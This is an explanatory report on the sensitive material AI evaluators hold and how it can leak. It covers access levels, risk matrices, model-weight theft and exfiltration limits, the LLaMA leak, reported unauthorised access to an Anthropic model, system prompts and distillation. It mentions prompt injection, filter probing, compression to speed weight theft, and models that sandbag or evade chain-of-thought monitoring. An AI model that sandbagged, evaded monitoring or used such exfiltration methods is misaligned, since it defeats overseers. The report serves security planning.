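# Sensitive Material That AI Evaluators Handle, and Why It Needs Protection

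## What sensitive material do AI evaluators hold, and whose is it?

AI evaluation is the testing of an artificial intelligence system to find out what it can do, how it tends to behave, and whether its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitors meant to stop a model from doing harm or helping with it. The companies that develop the most capable models, usually called frontier models, run many of these tests themselves and let outsiders run some, often in the weeks before a release. An outside evaluator testing whether an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon needs the model itself, or at least access to it. By the end of the test, the evaluator also has a record of how much the model helped and what made it help.

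*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written by the British government's AI Security Institute before February 2025, calls such material "extremely sensitive". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything that bears on the safety of its Claude models, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as figures on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows evaluators material it will not show the public, and the evaluators share their evidence and conclusions.

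### Who the evaluators are

Independent organisations do much of the best-known testing. METR, a nonprofit, measures how far models can carry out substantial tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity and SecureBio on biological risk. Some work with several developers at once. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator who has seen inside two companies can unintentionally carry know-how from one to the other.

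Governments have set up their own institutes. AISI tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. These institutes can base tests on government knowledge of real threats, which private organisations would rarely see.

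Contractors work on the developer's own testing programme. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes outside specialists who design tests for a company's internal use, such as biologists who know which dual-use risks an AI researcher would miss. Contractors are hard to distinguish from independent evaluators. For example, Anthropic counts the consultancy Accenture among its independent evaluators, and Accenture's work includes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models.

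Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the developer. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

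Few evaluators have this much access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the public access of an ordinary user, while a few had early or privileged access. A small number of organisations therefore hold the most sensitive items below, while nearly all evaluators hold test tasks, transcripts and findings.

### One test, from contract to report

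Evaluators hold sensitive material even before they get access to a model. AISI designs and reviews its tests and drafts the report in advance, so that staff can start testing as soon as they get access. It therefore already has held-out tasks (tasks that it keeps from the public, from developers and from training data) and the rubrics for marking the answers. The tasks are based on risk models, which describe how a particular kind of attacker could use AI to cause a particular harm. A detailed risk model often requires highly sensitive information about the attackers and their methods.

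The contract is usually confidential too. Even the fact that a developer has a new model ready for testing would interest a competitor. AISI gives each main company and each pre-release exercise its own code name, and it divides its staff into groups with lists of named members, so that people outside a test do not learn what the testers are working on.

At the handover, the evaluator receives account credentials and access to a version of the model. This may be a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) saved at one point in training. AISI also asks for a "helpful-only" version, one without the training to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal can hide what a model is able to do. The developer then shares documents and holds conversations about the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's messages), the safeguards planned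 for release and its own test results. Charnock and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, together with details of the safeguards' architecture, documented vulnerabilities and internal content policy, all of which would have been very useful to an attacker.

The evaluator also produces new sensitive material during the test. Each run leaves a transcript of the prompts, the answers, the model's actions and sometimes its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it answers). Some transcripts contain a working jailbreak, an input that makes the model ignore its safeguards. A model being tested for hacking skill may find a flaw in real software. If the evaluator fine-tunes the model (trains it further on chosen examples), the result can be more dangerous than what the developer supplied, and AISI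 notes that such a system needs protection that matches the added danger. The prompts can also contain personal data. To simulate inexperienced users realistically, AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between such users and AI systems.

The evaluator also exposes its own material, because its tasks run through the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. AISI therefore wants non-logging guarantees, which are promises that the developer will not keep the evaluator's queries.

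Evaluators give the developer their findings, perhaps with the attacks that worked, while the public gets a shorter, redacted version. When AISI wrote its account, it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that touched on national security. After the report is released, the evaluator's systems still hold any account credentials that nobody has cancelled, as well as the full transcripts, unless the contract requires the evaluator to destroy them.

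### Who is harmed if it escapes

A file's legal owner is often not the party that a leak would hurt, so this material is better sorted by who would be harmed. That gives four groups.

If weights, checkpoints, system prompts, design details, training methods or release plans leaked or were stolen, the developer would suffer, mostly commercially. Some of the harm would fall on the public, because a thief who has a model without safeguards can use it against anyone.

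An evaluator's held-out tasks, rubrics and methods may have taken months to build, and they lose value once a model has trained on them. A developer has no commercial reason of its own to protect them, and may even benefit if its models score better on tasks they have already trained on.

Some of the material concerns outsiders who have not agreed to anything: users whose conversations appear in logs, owners of software in which a test has found a flaw, and people or companies that an AI system has harmed in an incident under investigation. The usual legal safeguard, a non-disclosure agreement, binds only the evaluator and the developer. A hospital whose software has an unpatched flaw is not a party to it and will probably not know that the evaluator's file exists.

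The last group is states, whose material includes intelligence about attackers, specialist knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and test results on how much a model adds to what a hostile group could already do.

A single transcript can belong to all four groups, so deleting one party's secret leaves the others in place. A transcript of a hacking test, for example, may contain the chain of thought of the developer's model, the evaluator's secret task, a flaw in a third party's software and a technique that a security agency would rather keep out of circulation.

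### Copies, connections and three kinds of failure

Information security specialists divide harm to material into three kinds: loss of confidentiality, loss of integrity and loss of availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the material. Meta lost the confidentiality of its model LLaMA after distributing it to approved outside researchers in February 2023, when the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Integrity means that nobody has altered the material without authority. An intruder who changes a few scores in an evaluator's results, so that a model seems to fall below a danger threshold, destroys their integrity without taking anything. Availability means that authorised people can get the material when they need it. If a developer retires the version of a model that an evaluator tested, nobody outside can repeat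 the test, which is why Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access even after an update. Brundage and colleagues include only confidentiality and integrity in their definition of information-security risk, which is reasonable for a developer worried about theft, but an evaluator also depends on availability.

The risk also depends on whether an evaluator has a copy of the material or can only access it remotely. The LLaMA researchers had copies of the weights, and once these were on BitTorrent, Meta could not get them back. Most evaluators of closed models use an application programming interface (API), a connection that carries prompts to the developer's servers and answers back, so the weights never leave those servers. Someone who broke into the evaluator's office could steal transcripts and tasks but not the model, and the developer could cut the connection within minutes of hearing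 about the break-in.

Remote access is also vulnerable, because credentials can be stolen. Hurel and colleagues cite an August 2025 case from outside AI evaluation, in which attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The attackers used the tokens to extract large volumes of customer data. With enough queries, an attacker can also train an imitation of a model on its answers. An evaluator who sees log-probabilities, the model's numerical estimates for each possible next word or word fragment, can use them to work out parts of the model's architecture.

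### Three levels of access

Evaluators' access varies from test to test, and until recently there were no common terms for it. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, each combining access to the model, information about it, and time to work.

- Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs, including the chain of thought, and can test checkpoints and helpful-only versions and switch filters off. The developer supplies the system prompt, a general description of the training topics, brief statements about its internal tests and details of its safety measures.
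- Access Level 2 (AL2) is grey-box access with substantial information. It adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, log-probabilities, the responses of the safety classifiers, and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own evaluations.
- Access Level 3 (AL3) is white-box access with comprehensive information. The evaluator can view and change the model's internal activity as it runs, and can examine the classifiers directly. It also sees a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, the thresholds at which filters trigger, and the collections of adversarial prompts that the developer uses in safety training.

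The time allowed is at least 20 business days for AL1 and AL2, and longer for AL3. In practice, evaluators of some earlier Claude models had about a week.

The levels rank depth of access, which does not track sensitivity exactly. A helpful-only model belongs to AL1, the shallowest level, yet it is the version a criminal would most like to use. Nothing on the list for AL3, the deepest level, requires the developer to hand over the model's weights, since even white-box work can in principle be done through an API. Charnock and colleagues built the scheme from public documents and expert discussions, and concede that it may not match the access companies actually grant. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

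The labels' meanings have already begun to change. Hurel and colleagues adopted AL1 to AL3 four months later but placed system prompts and the raw chain of thought at AL2. Two parties who agree on "AL1" may therefore disagree about whether it includes the system prompt.

### RUSI's seven risks and its matrix

The RUSI paper deals with what can go wrong once a developer has granted access. Hurel and colleagues distinguish seven security risks:

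- Model theft: an adversary gets a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers.
- Capability reconstruction: an adversary learns enough about the training process to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model itself, for instance by planting a backdoor, and the change persists for every later user.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets round the safeguards through the model's inputs and leaves the model unchanged.
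- Accidental exposure: a human or technical error reveals sensitive information about the model, as with LLaMA.
- Credential compromise: an adversary uses an evaluator's stolen login.
- Access persistence: access stays live after the agreed period and an adversary exploits it.

Weaponisation, the use of a model's abilities to do real harm, appears separately as an outcome that several of these risks can lead to.

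The access-risk matrix rates these categories against eight types of access. A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and the attack would be significantly harder without it. Medium means the access meaningfully helps, and low means its contribution is indirect or limited. A dash marks an unrated combination.

| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
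|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, read | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, write | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
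| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude from the matrix that every type of access carries some risk, even plain querying. They rate write access to a model's internals as the riskiest, because whoever has it can tamper with the model's behaviour directly, and querying and evaluation data as the least risky overall. They also conclude that stolen credentials and lingering access make every other threat worse, whatever the type of test. They note that the ratings can be subjective, as those for training and evaluation data show.

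These are expert judgements, and the paper presents them as indicative. RUSI consulted 39 people from developers, evaluators, government and civil society, through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and some individual consultations. Google supported the project financially or otherwise, and the paper says that its views are not necessarily Google's. The paper covers only closed models, and only access by evaluation companies and independent researchers, not by government regulators or law enforcement. Each cell gives a single rating and doesn't show how much the experts differed.

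There is even less evidence from real events. Hurel and colleagues warn that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their examples do not necessarily come from third-party evaluation. The Drift case concerned a sales tool. Their example of access persistence is an Anthropic contractor that left a folder of fine-tuning guidance open to the public, which looks more like accidental exposure. The LLaMA leak is the closest to third-party evaluation, because outside researchers had received the model.

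The top of the ranking still looks sound. Write access has four high ratings, more than any other row, and the argument for putting it there is simple. The bottom of the ranking is less well supported. Configuration has no high ratings and evaluation data has one, so the claim that evaluation data is among the least risky does not follow from a count of the cells.

### What the rating of evaluation data leaves out

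That low rating matters because evaluators hold more evaluation data than any other sensitive material. The reasons in the matrix all concern the developer's model. Test results may reveal what the model can do, where development is heading, and what weaknesses are known, and a threat model may help an attacker choose a target. The matrix rates what an attacker gains against a closed frontier model, and a low overall rating is defensible on that basis because none of this material gives anyone a copy of the model or the power to alter it.

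That question leaves out other people's losses. If an evaluator's held-out tasks leak into training data, the developer's model is no less secure, but the evaluator can no longer trust its scores. The matrix has no column for that loss, or for harm to a user whose private conversation appears in a transcript or to the owner of software whose unpatched flaw the transcript describes. Evaluation data does rate high for accidental exposure, but that category is defined to cover only information about the model. The paper recommends controls that address some of these dangers, including secure storage of transcripts and coordinated disclosure, but its ratings do not count these dangers.

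Evaluation data is also a very broad category, covering both a published benchmark score and the full record of an attempt to extract weapons advice. Charnock and colleagues place brief statements about internal tests at AL1 and full reports and transcripts at AL3, partly because detailed transcripts may contain hazardous information about specific pathogens or ways around the safeguards. The matrix assigns evaluation data as a whole to AL1 and AL2.

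A developer can reasonably start from RUSI's ratings when deciding what an evaluator may access, but an evaluator deciding how to store its own files needs to ask what each file contains and who else appears in it. For example, the transcript of a hacking test that found a real flaw would fall in one of the matrix's lowest-rated rows, yet an attacker who stole it could use it to break into somebody's network before the software's owner had heard of the flaw.

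## What could someone do with a stolen copy of a model's weights?

Unlike transcripts and test results, which describe a model, the weights are the model itself, apart from the software that runs it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, singled them out from a developer's other secrets because they are the product of the enormous amounts of data and computing power, and the improvements in method, that go into training a frontier model. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of that training without paying for it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

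### What the thief gains and still lacks

When a customer uses a closed model, the prompts pass through the developer's servers, where the developer can filter them, look for signs of misuse and close the account. Someone who runs a stolen copy on their own machines escapes all these controls.

Someone with a stolen copy can also train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Hurel and colleagues cite 2023 work by Simon Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B with an efficient kind of fine-tuning. Hurel and colleagues also describe WormGPT, a tool that used the model GPT-J 6B to write phishing messages and malware. Its creator claimed to have trained the model further on malware data. The developers of both models had published the weights, so nobody had to steal them, but the same methods would work on stolen weights.

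The thief can copy the files without limit and pass them on. The developer cannot recall or count the copies, and if it later repairs a flaw in the official model, the stolen copies keep the flaw. Attackers can also practise on a stolen copy, unobserved, before attacking the official model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists several tasks that leaked weights make easier, including finding inputs that make the model go wrong and extracting confidential information from its training data.

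To use the weights, a thief still needs hardware and inference code, the software that turns a prompt into an answer. The code has to match the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that the weights fit into. RAND did not expect this requirement to delay a thief for long. A description of the architecture is short enough for an engineer to remember, many employees need to know it, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

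Hardware is a bigger obstacle, though a temporary one. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual learned numbers, takes up 2.1 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. An Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the thief would need 27 of them to hold the weights, plus some memory for the calculation. That rules out most hobbyists but not a company, a state or a criminal group with money to rent machines. Running the model is cheap compared with training it. In 2024 RAND put the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which is about 750 words.

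### How long the copying takes

The size of the files also makes them slow to steal. Copying the 2.1 terabytes in the example takes about 4.7 hours at 1 gigabit a second, or about 19 days at 10 megabits a second. A security team could easily miss an unusual transfer that finishes overnight, but it has a much better chance of noticing one that runs for nearly three weeks.

A thief can shorten the wait by shrinking the files. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will keep only four bits of each weight, because models still perform decently at that precision. This cuts the example model to 525 gigabytes. The table compares both versions of the model with a system prompt of 20,000 characters (about 20 kilobytes). Its last column uses a much stricter limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, RAND's example for a server where researchers may run their own code on the weights.

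| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, two bytes each | 2.1 terabytes | 4.7 hours | 19 days | About 600 years |
| Reduced weights, four bits each | 525 gigabytes | 70 minutes | 5 days | About 150 years |
| A long system prompt | 20 kilobytes | Under a second | Under a second | 3 minutes |

Limits on outgoing data cannot protect small secrets, as the last row shows. Even the strictest limit in the table lets the whole prompt out in three minutes, and a password would take less than a second. A limit low enough to stop such a leak would also block the service's ordinary answers, which are about as long as the secrets. A developer has to protect passwords, prompts and test questions by controlling who can read them.

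### Do limits on outgoing data work?

One way to protect the weights is to limit how much data can leave the data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used to get in. Most other defences depend on someone having foreseen the attack. Anthropic limits outgoing data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which also recommends that inference servers send messages only in response to incoming requests.

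The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about limiting how much data can leave the developer's systems. Some thought limits extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate users. A popular model sends out a great deal of text, and a limit high enough to allow that text could also let a thief take the weights out slowly. Compressing the text would let the developer set a lower limit without cutting off its customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further and suggests that the most capable models should send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would then write the full text for the user.

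Thieves can use compression too. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes it as a way to make theft more feasible, but still lists strict upload limits among the simplest and most effective defences. Weights are generally harder to compress than text, but a thief may accept a slightly worse model to get a smaller file. RAND therefore recommends setting the upload limit as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size.

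RAND suggests that each approved researcher could receive 1 gigabyte of output a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need almost 44 years to take the four-bit version of the example model. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need ten and a half months. That would fall to about four months if the files could be compressed to a tenth of their original size. The quota is therefore a strong defence against one insider but a much weaker one against an intruder who controls every account.

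A limit also has to cover every outgoing connection from every place that stores the weights, as *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* notes. It doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. It also doesn't protect a copy that the developer has deliberately sent to an evaluator, because that copy is only as safe as the evaluator's network.

### Reading weights, fine-tuning and holding a copy

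People use "access to the weights" for three different arrangements. In one, the evaluator keeps a copy on its own machines. The developer can demand the copy back but has no technical way to enforce this, and anyone who breaks into those machines gets everything described above.

An evaluator's program can run on the developer's servers, examine the weights or the activity they produce as the model runs, and send back only results. This is safer only if someone controls what those results can contain. RAND warns that a program that returns a single weight on request can return all of them if someone runs it often enough. A program that lets users choose how to score the model's errors, and then reports the score, also gives away the weights, though less obviously.

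An evaluator who fine-tunes a model through an interface uploads training examples and gets access to the changed model, but never sees its weights. Theft is then a smaller worry than what the changed model will agree to do, though the developer still hosts that model and can delete it at the end of the test. Hurel and colleagues' matrix rates reading a model's internals as a greater theft risk than changing them.

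White-box evaluators often want to run their own code, and RAND found that much popular software for studying a model's internals requires full access to the weights. It suggests doing such work in a room with an isolated network. Researchers there can do what they like with the weights, but the machines have no wired or wireless connection to the outside, and nobody may carry a storage device in or out. People can take out only what they remember or write down. RAND concedes that this setup is expensive and hard to scale. It would suit embedded evaluators best, since they already work on the developer's premises.

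### Have outside evaluators ever held frontier weights?

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that many evaluators require and receive direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests, such as probing a model's internal activity or repeating a test offline to check the result. They also write, in what at first seems a contradiction, that to the best of their knowledge no external evaluator has received an unencrypted copy of frontier weights for the purpose of protecting a benchmark.

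Both statements can be true. The claim about many evaluators covers any kind of direct access, for several purposes. Trask and colleagues add that such access tends to go to evaluators with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. The claim that nobody has received a copy covers only outsiders, frontier models and the purpose of keeping test questions from the developer. An evaluator who studied weights on a developer's server would fit the first claim without contradicting the second.

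The broad claim is the weaker of the two because Trask and colleagues name no evaluator, model or date to support it. It also fits poorly with Charnock and colleagues' January 2026 statement that they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. Trask and colleagues may be counting people whom Charnock and colleagues would not call outsiders, or practice may have changed between the two papers.

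There is also no documented case of an outside evaluator holding a copy of a closed frontier model's weights. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has wide internal access but may not see the model's architecture. In the pilot that Trask and colleagues describe, Google's weights went into a sealed computing environment and never reached the evaluators in readable form. Evaluators do hold the weights of open models, but anyone can obtain those. Undocumented cases may exist because, as Brundage and colleagues note, developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms rarely become public. Still, on the present evidence, outside evaluators hold copies of closed frontier weights very rarely, if at all.

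### The LLaMA leak

The best-known leak of weights from outside a developer was that of Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, which happened because researchers had received copies. LLaMA was then one of the most capable language models, and according to Hurel and colleagues, Meta sent it out without restricting access to the underlying data, software and model. The model then appeared on BitTorrent, where users download files directly from one another, so there is no central server for a company to shut down. The news site The Verge was reporting the leak by 8 March.

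In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. RAND later described the leak as irreversible and said there was arguably a second case, involving a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

Hurel and colleagues classify the leak as "accidental exposure". That describes Meta's part, but somebody must have chosen to upload the files. Meta had approved each recipient, but its approval could not prevent a recipient from sharing the model or losing it to an intruder. One careless or dishonest recipient was enough to cause a leak, and the risk grew with every copy Meta sent.

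The LLaMA leak is limited evidence about evaluators. Meta was distributing the model for research, far more widely than any developer now shares a closed frontier model for testing. LLaMA was also much weaker than the models evaluators test today, so its leak can show how easily a developer loses control of weights, but not how much damage people would do with a stolen copy of a current model.

### RAND's five security levels

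The defences a developer needs depend on who wants the weights. In 2024 RAND listed 38 ways of stealing them, from guessed passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked experts which kinds of attacker could manage each one. It interviewed 32 people from governments, the security industry and AI companies, and used their answers to draw up five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which builds on the one below.

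| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption where practical, a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | A few central copies, which even authorised staff reach only through restricted software |
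| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for serving users; eight independent layers |

RAND did not intend the levels as a formal standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

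Other organisations have since adopted the scale. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, one of twelve company policies listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has used it to recommend levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, hosts a taskforce on reaching SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, proposes a national programme to reach that level, so that the United States has the option of protecting its AI systems from the most capable states if that becomes strategically important. A separate RAND report considers ways to make companies comply with security standards, from government enforcement to self-regulation.

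DeepMind's recommendations cover the security a model should have. Estimates of the security companies actually have come mainly from outsiders. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which would leave them exposed to capable states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states only that current best practice falls short of SL5. Even SL3 may be too high an estimate under a strict reading of RAND's measures, because RAND noted that many ordinary ways of working gave staff direct access to the full weights, which SL3 forbids.

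If a developer at SL3 gives its weights to an evaluator at SL1, the weights are in effect protected only at SL1. RAND lists 38 routes to theft, and one is to steal a less secure copy held elsewhere. Its SL3 measures therefore require any supplier with access to sensitive material to match the developer's own security, including guarded or locked data centres, frequent searches for intruders and repeated screening of staff. A small nonprofit could hardly afford all this for a few tests a year, so it makes more sense for the evaluator to work where the developer already keeps the weights.

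### Why a login is sensitive without the weights

Most evaluators get a login instead of a copy of the weights. A thief who steals a login cannot copy the model, but can use it for as long as the login works. How serious this is depends mostly on which version of the model the login gives access to. An ordinary customer account gives a thief nothing they could not buy. A login to a reduced-safeguard model, one supplied for testing with some safeguards switched off, gives them answers the public version would refuse to provide. A few hours of access may be enough for a thief who wants help with one attack, and they do not need to find a jailbreak, rent hardware or fine-tune the model.

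An unreleased model is also sensitive because its developer may not have finished the safeguards and competitors would like to know what it can do. If it is unusually good at finding software flaws, early access also gives an attacker time to exploit them before anyone fixes them.

A developer can cancel a stolen login, which gives it a great advantage over a victim of weight theft. But it first has to notice the misuse, and this is harder when the login belongs to an evaluator. Evaluators send large numbers of alarming prompts, so a thief's prompts may look normal. If the developer has guaranteed not to log prompts, it may have no record of them. An unlogged connection to a helpful-only model also conflicts with RAND's SL3 measures, under which sufficiently capable models should have no separate interface that avoids the usual limits and monitoring.

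No arrangement fully satisfies both sides. A developer could promise not to keep the text of queries but still record their timing, number and origin. These records would reveal a login from an unexpected country, but not a thief quietly using the evaluator's own computer. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, hardware security keys, a search for dormant accounts and an assessment of the evaluator's security before access begins. They make the developer responsible for the technical measures and both parties responsible for most of the rest.

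### The reported access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, several news outlets reported a case of this kind at Anthropic. The company had not publicly released the model involved, Claude Mythos Preview, which had strong cybersecurity abilities. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* names Apple and Goldman Sachs among the few partners that had access. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group in a private Discord channel guessed the model's web address and gained access on the day Anthropic announced it.

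Most of the details come from Bloomberg, whose account Fortune (2026) relayed on 23 April. One member of the group was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and so already had some legitimate access. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Bloomberg reported that the group had used Mythos continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks.

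An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed only that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web adds that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. In these statements, Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that the group used the model. The outlets rely on the same original report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The claim that the group did no harm also warrants caution, because it covers only the period up to late April and may rest on the group's own word.

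None of the three reports describes a theft of weights or identifies the vendor as an evaluator. The same route would work just as well against an evaluator, because its login is also stored in an outside organisation's systems and its staff also learn how a developer names its models and where it puts them. The group could still use Mythos when Bloomberg published its report, although cutting off access should have been simple because the model never left the servers that hosted it.

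## Why are system prompts, reasoning records and design details kept confidential?

The people who reportedly accessed Claude Mythos Preview guessed its location from information about Anthropic's past practices. Information about a model can be worth protecting even when the model is secure. Evaluators may receive much of this information, including the system prompt and filter settings, the model's raw reasoning, details of how the developer built the model, and the developer's unpublished test results.

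### System prompts and filter settings

A system prompt may set the model's tone, list the tools it can use and name subjects it must avoid. Filter settings control what a separate program blocks before a message reaches the model or an answer reaches the user. An evaluator wants both in order to work out which layer stopped a harmful request. If the model refused only because of one line in the prompt, it may comply in a customer's product that uses a different prompt.

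An attacker who has read the system prompt can write a more precise prompt injection, for example by naming the right tool or claiming an exception that the prompt allows. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model will process, such as an email or a web page. Hurel and colleagues describe a flaw that Aim Security Labs found in early 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot leak private data to an outside server.

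OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance for developers from a software security nonprofit, warns against treating the system prompt as a secret. Anyone who uses a system for long enough can work out most of its rules from its answers. A model may also fail to follow its instructions, so other software has to enforce any rule that matters. OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day. A leak would reveal the limit, but the mistake would be relying on the chatbot to enforce it.

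Some developers, including Anthropic and xAI, publish the system prompts for their consumer chatbots. Collections of leaked prompts are easy to find, and OWASP links to several.

The two views are compatible. In one of OWASP's own scenarios, an attacker extracts a prompt that forbids running code and then writes an injection to get round that rule. The leak saves the attacker some trial and error, which is a reason to take moderate care of a prompt. How much more care it needs depends on its contents:

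- Credentials, such as a password or an access key, work for anyone who reads them. They shouldn't be in a prompt at all, and an evaluator who finds one should tell the developer at once.
- Business rules, such as a lender's loan limits, may belong to a customer of the developer who knows nothing about the test.
- Descriptions of user roles show an attacker which accounts are worth stealing.
- References to unreleased products, such as a tool the developer has not announced, would interest competitors until the launch.

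The case for keeping filter settings secret is stronger. A filter typically gives each message a score and blocks those above a threshold. An attacker with an ordinary account learns only whether a message got through, and repeated failures may draw attention to the account. An attacker with a copy of the filter could try thousands of wordings in private and send only one that passes. OWASP's advice to put security outside the prompt doesn't solve this problem, because the filter is already outside the prompt and no filter catches everything.

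### Raw reasoning and token probabilities

Developers often show customers only a summary of a model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving several evaluators the full chain of thought so they could look for scheming and for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model could not solve the problem or chose not to, and the reasoning may show which it was. This evidence is imperfect, however. OpenAI reported in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that models of that class could evade its monitoring of their reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to try.

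Token probabilities, usually supplied as log-probabilities, help evaluators measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who sees only the answers needs several thousand runs to estimate the rate. With the probabilities, the evaluator can often estimate it from far fewer. The same probabilities also reveal architectural details, including the width of the model's internal layers, which Charnock and colleagues count as sensitive intellectual property.

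Developers guard raw reasoning mainly because rivals can train models on it. This gives them a reason to treat it as a trade secret, which is roughly information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A developer that let evaluators share raw reasoning freely would struggle to show that it had taken such steps. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published treat all outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Under one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which remain covered for as long as they stay secret.

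### How distillation works

Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A rival who does it without permission would go through these steps:

1. Choose an ability, such as writing software, and prepare a large number of prompts that call for it.
2. Send the prompts to the stronger model, known as the teacher.
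3. Store each prompt with the teacher's answer and any reasoning the teacher revealed.
4. Train a weaker model, the student, to produce similar text when it receives the same prompts.

A developer can also have one model grade answers, then use the scores to train another model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese company DeepSeek of having Claude grade answers against a rubric.

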